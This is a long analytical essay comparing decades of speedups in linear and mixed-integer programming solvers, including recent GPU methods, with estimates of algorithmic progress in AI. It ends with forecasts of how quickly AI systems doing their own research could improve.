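Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends only loosely on faster hardware. Around the time Apple's M1 chip came out, Gurobi complained that for four years it had found no machines significantly better than its own. At one point it asked its supplier to build more of a two-year-old model. Its solver kept improving in those years, though more slowly than before. The company could still increase its computing by buying more machines, so this shows only that progress did not require each machine to be faster.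 Many of the ideas behind the 1998 jump in MIP speed were decades old, so developers needed computing to implement and test them, not to invent them.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of small cores that apply the same instruction to different data. According to Koch's team, none of the leading LP or MIP solvers used GPUs as recently as 2020. The simplex method is a poor fit for them because its steps depend on each other and involve few numbers at a time. Huang and colleagues report that in 2023 Gurobi still maintained that GPUs were badly suited to the sparse linear algebra in LP. By the end of 2025, Gurobi offered a GPU method.

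The algorithm changed to the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternately adjusts a plan and a set of prices. For the workshop that makes desks and bookcases, it could start with any plan and any hourly prices for machine time and finishing. If a desk earns more than its hours cost at those prices, the method slightly increases the number of desks in the plan, and if it earns less, the method reduces it. Bookcases are adjusted the same way. If the plan then needs more than the 24 machine hours available, the price of a machine hour rises, and if it needs fewer, the price falls towards zero. The price update uses the plan projected one step ahead, because otherwise the plan and the prices could circle the answer forever.

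The method ends with 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, and with prices of $7.50 and $5 an hour. At those prices the available hours are worth 24 × 7.50 + 6 × 5 = $210. The plan also earns $210, which proves that no plan earns more.

PDHG's main work in each round is multiplying the constraint matrix by a list of numbers, which thousands of cores can share. It never solves a system of equations, but it progresses slowly near the end. Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez explain in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs* that once barrier is near a precise answer, its error shrinks very quickly, roughly from 0.01 to 0.0001 to 0.00000001. PDHG at best removes a fixed fraction of the error in each round.

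Applegate and colleagues published PDLP, a version of PDHG, in 2021. GAMS (2025), a company that sells optimization software, credits PDLP with starting the current interest in the method. GPU versions followed, beginning with cuPDLP. *cuPDLP+* (2025) lists Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt among the solvers that this work influenced, and GAMS (2026) calls the adoption of PDHG a major trend of 2025.

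Mittelmann compared LP solvers on CPUs and GPUs in October 2025. The times below are averages over 65 models for finding any optimal solution, not necessarily a corner.

| Solver | Hardware | Average time | Models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel desktop CPU | 25.3 seconds | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel desktop CPU | 421 seconds | 50 |
| cuPDLP | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 47.1 seconds | 56 |
| cuPDLPx | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 41.1 seconds | 61 |
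| HPR-LP | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 64.3 seconds | 59 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 22.4 seconds | 62 |
| COPT-G | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 21.2 seconds | 64 |

On the CPU, PDLP was about 17 times slower than COPT, so anyone who tested it only there would have considered it a step backwards for the average model. On the GPU, cuPDLP took less than twice as long as COPT did on the CPU. The GPU would have helped simplex little, and PDHG, the algorithm behind PDLP and cuPDLP, was uncompetitive on average without the GPU, so most of the gain comes from using PDHG and the GPU together.

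Mittelmann stopped the GPU solvers after 1,000 seconds but let the CPU solvers run for 15,000. If he recorded each failure as the time limit, a failure raised a GPU solver's average much less than a CPU solver's. Counting each of cuPDLP's nine failures as 15,000 seconds would raise its average to about 73 seconds, and the same adjustment would put cuOpt slightly behind COPT on the CPU. The H100, a data-centre processor, also costs far more than a desktop CPU.

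A solver's speed depends on its code as well as its mathematics. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that the basic algorithm in cuPDLPx is a special case of the one in HPR-LP, yet cuPDLPx was about 1.6 times faster on the same GPU in Mittelmann's test. Chen and colleagues, who work on HPR-LP, had found that solver the best GPU solver overall in their own experiments.

GPUs help older methods as well as the new one. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Pacaud and colleagues, 2025) describes growing interest in running interior-point methods on GPUs, now that efficient GPU software exists for solving their systems of equations. According to NVIDIA, cuOpt reached second place in the public rankings in October 2025 by running PDLP and a barrier (interior-point) method at the same time.

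Touretzky and colleagues, who work for Gurobi, ran PDHG and barrier on CPUs and GPUs. On a timetabling model, moving from the CPU to the GPU of the same NVIDIA chip improved PDHG's time by 63% and barrier's by 50%. If these are reductions in running time, the hardware speedup was 2.7 for PDHG and 2 for barrier. The ratio of the two, which measures the interaction between algorithm and hardware, is about 1.3. The GPU improved barrier's time by only 7% compared with a faster AMD processor, so the hardware speedup also depends on which CPU is the baseline. PDHG was the best method for this model on both the CPU and GPU of the NVIDIA chip, while barrier was the best for a mining model on all the hardware.

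Most models are like the second. PDHG beat Gurobi's default settings on only 72 of the company's 2,633 test models, and by more than a factor of two on 17. Touretzky and colleagues point out that the collection is biased towards LPs that simplex or barrier can already solve, which puts a new combination of algorithm and hardware at a disadvantage.

*Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website by Matt Miltenberger, suggests that the old and new methods suit different models. In results from January 2026 that include GPUs, choosing the best solver for each model was about 3.2 times faster than using the best single solver for all. In a CPU-only test that required a corner solution, it was only 1.15 times faster.

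GPU solvers can also gain speed by accepting less precise solutions. Huang and colleagues put the usual tolerance of GPU solvers at about one part in 10,000, while Touretzky and colleagues regard one part in a million as the usual standard. In Mittelmann's 2026 tests on 21 quadratic models, cuOpt took 3.5 times as long at the tighter tolerance and solved 16 models instead of 19. Most of Gurobi's customers also want a corner solution, which requires a further step called crossover. On the mining model, crossover took up most of the total time with PDHG.

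The case for GPUs is strongest on very large LPs. In Mittelmann's 2026 tests on NVIDIA's newer B200, HPR-LP solved a model with 250 million variables and a billion nonzeros in 41 minutes. That model has more than eight times as many variables as zib03, but the two are different problems, and HPR-LP's answer was probably less precise than the one for zib03. Memory was again a limit, and COPT-G, the fastest solver on the ordinary models, ran out of memory on 7 of 12 very large ones.

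### Software and GPUs improving together

Mittelmann also repeated his 65-model test on the B200, and every GPU solver he retested had a lower average time than on the H100, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. But he used newer software too, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new processor alone.

GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) comes closer to separating the two, for MIP rather than LP. It scores solvers on how quickly they find good plans in ten minutes. At each moment, a solver's penalty is 2 if it has no plan yet, and otherwise the relative distance of its best plan from the optimum. The score is the average penalty over the ten minutes. A solver that finds nothing for one minute, has a plan 10% from the optimum for the next four, and then finds the optimum scores (2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0 × 5) / 10 = 0.24. These are cuOpt's average scores over 233 models, where lower is better:

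| Test, 2026 | cuOpt version | Small GPU (GB10) | Data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26.02 | 0.0887 | 0.0651 (H100) |
| April | 26.04 | 0.0426 | 0.0383 (B200) |
| September | 26.08 | 0.0393 | 0.0286 (B200) |
| October | 26.10 | 0.0088 | 0.0076 (B200) |

Between March and April, new software alone improved the score on the small GPU by a factor of 2.1. On the data-centre machines, new software and a switch from the H100 to the B200 together improved it by a factor of only 1.7. If the software had helped equally on both, the switch would have made the score worse. More likely, the new release helped less on the larger GPUs, which would be an interaction below 1.

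Over the seven months, the score on the small GPU improved tenfold, while in October the B200 scored only about 16% better than the small GPU. The tenfold figure is less certain because GAMS limited the solvers to ten threads in October and had noticed in the September round that setup time before cuOpt began work could distort the B200 results. The gain is also only 4.6-fold with an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one. Even so, most of it must be due to software, because the GPU type did not change. cuOpt is a young solver, and early improvements are usually the easiest.

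Solving a MIP also requires proving that a solution is optimal. In October cuOpt did this for 86 of the 233 models on the small GPU. GAMS also ran three commercial solvers on the machine's CPU, and all three proved optimality on 144 models. Gurobi still advises against using PDHG inside the search tree. Touretzky, Luce and colleagues explain that it could hardly restart as quickly there as simplex does and would also need crossover. For now, they recommend GPUs for MIP only when the first LP takes most of the running time.

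## How algorithmic progress in AI is measured

Researchers can time how long a MIP solver takes to finish, which it does when it proves that no better plan exists, but training a neural network has no such end point. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors, which shrink more slowly as training continues. So to compare old and new methods, researchers choose a level of performance and measure how much computation each method needs to reach it. If a method from 2012 needs 1,000 units of computation and one from 2019 needs 100, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold.

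Researchers measure algorithmic progress in AI by counting the floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, needed to train a model to a set accuracy. Like running two solvers on the same machine, this excludes the effect of faster hardware. But it also misses software improvements that reduce running time without reducing the number of operations, such as code that keeps a processor busier. Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That reduction came from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip, as well as better algorithms. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years.

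### AlexNet and effective compute

Hernandez and Brown's main measure of progress was the number of operations needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They retrained a series of later networks, mostly with public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. That is about 68% a year, almost the same as the 66% for LP solvers from 1988 to 2004. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

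Small choices affected the result. AlexNet reached its final accuracy after 90 training passes but was at 78.8% after 62, and stopping there would have lowered the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule of the newer networks, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

Effective compute combines this kind of gain with the growth in computation itself. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's accuracy grew 25-fold. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. A developer using only the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the computation of the largest run of 2012 to match the largest run of 2018. Hernandez and Brown call this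 calculation speculative. It assumes that a gain measured on photographs also applied to the largest runs of 2018, some of which trained programs to play board games.

On a log scale, algorithms account for only 20% of the 7.5-million-fold gain. This seems low compared with the solver figures, but the factor of 300,000 includes bigger budgets and the use of more chips at once, as well as faster hardware. The original Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives a hardware gain of 8 over those six years, which leaves a factor of about 37,500 for money and extra chips. Measured against the hardware gain alone, algorithms have a log share of 61%, close to the estimates for MIP. Bertsimas also counted extra processors as hardware progress in his supercomputer factor, but this is easier to justify for neural networks, which train on thousands of chips at once.

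The test starts in 2012 because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy. It leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed, just as the 50-fold MIP speedup leaves out the models that only new solvers could solve. Hernandez and Brown believe the omitted part is larger than the part they measured. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at Go might have taken at least 1,000 times more computation than AlphaGo needed.

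The research organization Epoch AI points out in *Algorithmic progress* that nobody can measure the gain from better algorithms directly, and that the choice of performance target can produce almost any estimate. An old network needs only a little more computation than a new one to reach an easy target, so algorithms look unimportant. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress. Koch's team had the same problem with MIPs that the old solvers never finished.

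### A formula fitted to 231 language models

Retraining old networks is expensive, so later studies mostly used published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and researchers had reported the loss of these models on three standard collections of text. Ho and his coauthors fitted variants of this formula:

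L = (A / Nᵃ) e^(−pt) + (B / Dᵇ) e^(−qt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The first term is the error from too small a network, and the second is the error from too little text. The fit determines the constants A, B, a, b, p and q. The two exponential factors shrink the errors a little each year, even if N and D stay the same, and this yearly shrinkage is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

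The fit gave a = 0.068, p = 0.004, b = 0.040 and q = 0.036. Better algorithms thus doubled the effective size of a network every (0.068 / 0.004) × ln 2 = 11.8 years, and the effective amount of text every (0.040 / 0.036) × ln 2 = 0.77 years. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubled every 1 / (1/11.8 + 1/0.77) = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. After repeating the fit on resampled data, Ho and colleagues reported a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At the median rate, the computation needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

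The data do not support the conclusion that almost all the progress came from better use of text, although the formula seems to imply it. The combined effect of p and q differs significantly from zero, but neither does on its own, because fits with a low p tend to have a high q.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, and algorithms have a log share of 42%. Ho and his coauthors also calculated Shapley values, which handle the interaction between algorithms and hardware by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Algorithms contributed only 5% to 40% by this measure, which divides up the improvement in prediction rather than the growth in effective compute.

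Like Bixby's chained MIP speedup, the 22,000 is an extrapolation. The largest gains in the data are smaller, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the computation of 2023. New methods and larger training runs also tended to arrive together, so it is hard to separate their effects with any formula. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by a co-author of the study, concedes that the formula wrongly assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. According to Parker Whitfill, a critic cited in the essay, this could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the essay also widens the confidence interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

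### Stitching benchmarks together

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of current models, which also write software and solve mathematical problems. Benchmarks for these abilities (scored sets of questions or tasks) rarely stay useful for long, because weak models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and strong models score close to 100% on easy ones. Bixby had the same problem with LPs and solved it by multiplying the results of overlapping tests.

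Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and fitted

score = σ(s(C − D)),

where C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Every model then has a capability on one scale, even if no benchmark covers both the oldest and the newest. GPT-4, from 2023, is at 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 2.65.

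To convert gains in capability into gains in efficiency, they assumed that C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the number of training operations, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

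This number depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly reduction in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means extra computation adds little capability, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The result depends on only twelve models, four from each family. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9×.

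By the same numbers, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year and would have risen by about 0.3 with computation held fixed, which would attribute roughly 54% of the increase to algorithms. But estimates of the second figure range from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%, which is consistent with an even split between algorithms and computation but doesn't establish one.

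Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Solvers also do better on some kinds of problems than others, but a tester can average their speedups over the same set of problems.

### Catching up with an older model

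The highest recent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method and covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several target scores on an index of ten benchmarks, its author listed the models that reached the target with less training computation than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in the computation needed. The median across targets was 16×, and an average with subjective weights was about 60×.

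The slopes for individual targets ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* explains how a single model can distort them. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of computation, not because anyone had made a great discovery that week. Even without Grok 3, the slope for that target stays above 3,000× a year, and dropping other models one at a time usually leaves a fast rate.

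Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method and found a median of about 10×, with results from 2× to 400×, but put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. The MIRI author replied that Ho and colleagues' preferred method relied on even fewer models, the twelve Llamas. Both criticisms are fair. MIRI's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Part of the difference from earlier estimates arises because matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total leaves out the computation that went into the larger model. A new solver would have a similar advantage if it started from an optimal plan that an old solver had taken a month to find. Distillation does reduce the computation needed to reproduce a capability, but it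 does not show how little computation would have been enough to reach that capability first.

Some of the gain also comes from using more computation after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about seven and a half months earlier. Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because it produced far more tokens per answer.

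A critic who commented on the post agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress but thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data. The critic forecast that the same method would show a reduction of about 13× over the following year, so the disagreement was more about what the number means than about its size.

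### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained their own networks to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started with the LSTM, a design that processes text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. Most current language models use its successor, the transformer, which can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

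One study first tested improvements separately, by changing one component of a neural network at a time and measuring how much more or less computation the network needed. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. Like families of cutting planes in a MIP solver, the improvements partly overlap, so multiplying their separate gains can overstate the total.

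Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of only about 76× in small networks, far short of 22,000×, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. They looked for the rest in scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the amount of computation.

In a simplified example of such an improvement, an old method needs 1,000 times more computation each time it halves its error, while a new one needs only 100 times more. Both have the same error at one unit of computation.

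| Error | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/8 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

Someone who discovers the new method and then scales it up will measure a gain of 10, then 100, then 1,000, without inventing anything more. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on how fast budgets grow. It also depends on the baseline, because a test against the new method itself would show no progress.

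The experiments showed this pattern. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Most of the newer refinements to the transformer, by contrast, helped about equally at every size tested. Gundlach's team then extrapolated to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

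| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| All the scale-independent improvements | 2.6× |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The choice of baseline also has a large effect on the measured rate of progress. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

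Whether algorithms contribute more than hardware also depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach's team estimates a total algorithmic gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years. At the 2023 scale, the algorithmic gain is about a hundred times the hardware gain. If hardware's gain is 32× in both cases, algorithms account for 46% of the combined speedup on a logarithmic scale at 10¹⁶ operations and 70% at the 2023 scale. Bixby's LP tests showed a similar pattern, with much larger speedups on the largest models.

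The LP result is much more secure than the 352× figure, because Bixby ran the old software on large models. Gundlach's largest network had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI. The 352× figure therefore extrapolates a trend across a more than 100,000-fold increase in computation. The researchers also warn that LSTMs might have scaled more efficiently with better settings, since the field took years to find good settings for transformers.

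They put the remaining gap between their total of 3,360 and the earlier estimate of 22,000 at a factor of 6.5. But their total starts in 2012, while the earlier estimate starts in 2014. Over the full eleven years, the rate they quote for the earlier study, 2.83× a year, would give about 93,000, and the gap would be nearly 28. Better training data might explain part of the gap, and the earlier estimate might also be too high.

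These results undermine the usual way of calculating effective compute, which multiplies computation by a single efficiency factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this formula misspecified and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough computation to exploit them. It also describes the evidence against the formula as conclusive. That description is too strong for an extrapolation from such small networks, but it is no longer safe to assume that better algorithms bring the same gain at every scale.

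### The cost of running a model

Unlike the one-time cost of training a model, inference cost is what users pay each time the model answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied inference cost in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token at the time, taken from archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

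Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can add little markup. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining reduction, about 3× a year, to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this estimate at 3.22×, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

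The rate of progress depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Solver speedups were likewise far larger for the hardest MIPs than for the average MIP. Distillation may explain part of the difference for AI, because it helps developers make cheap copies of the most capable models.

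The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grew larger and wrote longer answers. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as when the cost could rise. Comparing benchmark records without accounting for running costs therefore attributes some of the effect of extra computation to algorithms, as would a solver test that ran the new release on more cores than the old one.

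*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources give nearly the same halving time for the computation or cost needed for a fixed level of performance: 8 months in the estimate from Wikipedia and similar text; 6 months in a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 7½ months in the price estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three measure different things and could agree by chance.

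The main estimates, converted to yearly rates, are:

| Source | What had to stay fixed | Period | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training | loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | depends on scale |
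| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability across 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | score on an index | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall estimate of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |

In its 2026 review, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year for training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Even the low end is a little faster than the chained MIP record of about 1.9× a year. But the AI record is short, and most of the estimates in the table include improvements that a solver test would exclude.

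### Where the comparison with solvers fails

A solver comparison has a fixed goal. The optimum of a planning model was the same in 1988 as in 2003, and a solver that proves it has found the optimum has done everything the user asked. An AI benchmark, by contrast, only samples the ability people care about, so a language model that answers 80% of a set of science questions may do much worse on questions its developers never saw.

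Developers tune both solvers and language models to public tests. An over-tuned solver may be slower than expected on other problems, but its answers are still correct. An over-tuned language model may lack the skill being tested, so part of the measured fall in the computation needed for that skill may not be real. This makes Epoch AI only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because language models do carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

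Training data have no real counterpart in a solver test, where the old and new releases receive the same optimization model. Developers of language models now filter their text, choose the mix of subjects and add text written by other models. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less text because of better algorithms or better text. In the 2026 review, Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most of the progress, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. If efficiency grew 10× a year, it would have increased about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The differences between their designs seem too small to explain that.

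Distillation shows how much training data can matter. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the earlier model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Direct comparisons of ordinary training text have found smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, and the creators of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

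## What the solver record implies for AI forecasts

Some forecasters cite the solver record as evidence that AI could keep improving even if chips did not. Others use it to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces, which bears on whether AI systems that did their own research would improve faster and faster. The record is good evidence about the role of chips but much weaker evidence about the returns to research.

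### Software progress when chips improve slowly

Interest in solvers grew out of a debate about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) reviewed the evidence that human-level AI could lead to vastly superhuman AI in this way. Building chip factories takes years, so a very fast explosion would have to come mostly from software. MIRI explains in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that it collected the data in Grace's survey, including her MIP figures, to shed light on this debate.

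Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study of language models, cite LP and SAT solving among the fields where algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware "following Moore's law". That is true of Bixby's LP tests up to 2004, but not of later tests. Between 2001 and 2020, hardware gave only a 20-fold speedup, far less than Moore's law would have given, so software needed only a 20-fold gain to match it.

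Even so, MIP software became 50 times faster over those two decades, while individual processors were improving slowly. The standstill in LP after 2004 is less encouraging.

A slowdown in chip improvement would probably hurt AI less than a slowdown in spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, cites estimates that training computation has grown 4 to 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. If the first rate is 4.5, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 13.5-fold a year. Chips that double in performance every two years contribute a factor of only 1.4. Without better chips, effective compute would still grow about 9.5-fold a year if developers could keep increasing the number of chips they buy at the same rate.

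If training computation stopped growing, the rate would drop to threefold, and probably further, because much of the measured algorithmic gain in language models seems to depend on larger training runs. For this reason, a reader who commented on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* predicted that software alone would lead to something closer to a disappointment than to an "intelligence explosion".

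### Doublings of research and doublings of efficiency

A rate of progress does not show how much effort it took. A field that doubles its efficiency every year with the same number of researchers has much better prospects than one that needs twice as many researchers each year to do so. Forecasters measure the return on research effort with r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If cumulative research doubles and efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

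The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is efficiency, I is the amount of research under way at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho define r as λ/β in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

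The link with cumulative research is easiest to see when λ is 1. Multiplying both sides by A^β and integrating over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, once A^β is much larger than its starting value. Doubling cumulative research then doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β). Efficiency therefore doubles 1/β times, and 1/β equals r.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so I is proportional to A. Substituting A for I gives

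growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For other values of λ, the exponent is λ − β, which is also positive when r is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency the first time, after which two copies can work at once. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling needs:

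| Papers for successive doublings | Months for successive doublings | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that they add up to no more than eight months, so the model predicts infinite efficiency by then. Physical limits would stop the growth at some point, but nobody knows how far away they are.

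Progress can be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows about 30-fold in under a year.

### Estimates for LP, SAT and chess

Erdil and his co-authors estimated r for several kinds of software, including these:

| Field | Efficiency data | Measure of research | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
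| LP solvers | one figure, 9-fold in 20 years | authors of LP papers | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers | one figure, doubling every 2 years | authors of SAT papers | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28–6.90 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | tests completed per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

For LP solvers, r could easily be above or below 1. The estimate uses the ninefold speedup that Koch's team measured, which Erdil and colleagues date to 1998–2018 instead of 2001–2020. A single speedup cannot determine both β and λ, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and used the speedup to narrow it. Before they added any data, r had a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.03 to 37. The final median of 1.08 partly reflects that starting point. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors gives 1.51.

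The SAT estimate is higher but has a weaker basis. Erdil's team started from Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware speed doubles every two years. Koch's team found that hardware speed doubled only every 4.6 years for LP solvers. Using that figure would lower the simple ratio of growth rates for SAT from 4.17 to about 1.8, still above 1.

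For chess, which has by far the best data, dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, but fitting the full model to the 255 measurements gives 0.83. The simple ratios for LP and SAT could be off by a similar factor. In the fitted model, doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by only about 31%. If AI research followed the same pattern, progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 6% longer than the last.

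All these estimates are well above the 0.25 that Erdil's team found for productivity in the US economy, which helps explain why forecasters treat software as the most likely place for an explosion to start.

Forethought considers the solver and chess estimates less relevant to frontier AI and gives more weight to image recognition, where the estimate of r is 1.4 with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson conclude that r for AI software is probably above 1. The LP figure adds little support for this, since it is close to 1 and has a wide range. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden describe a scenario in which software alone delivers more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace, but they acknowledge that guesswork strongly affects the results.

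### How the choice of speedup changes r

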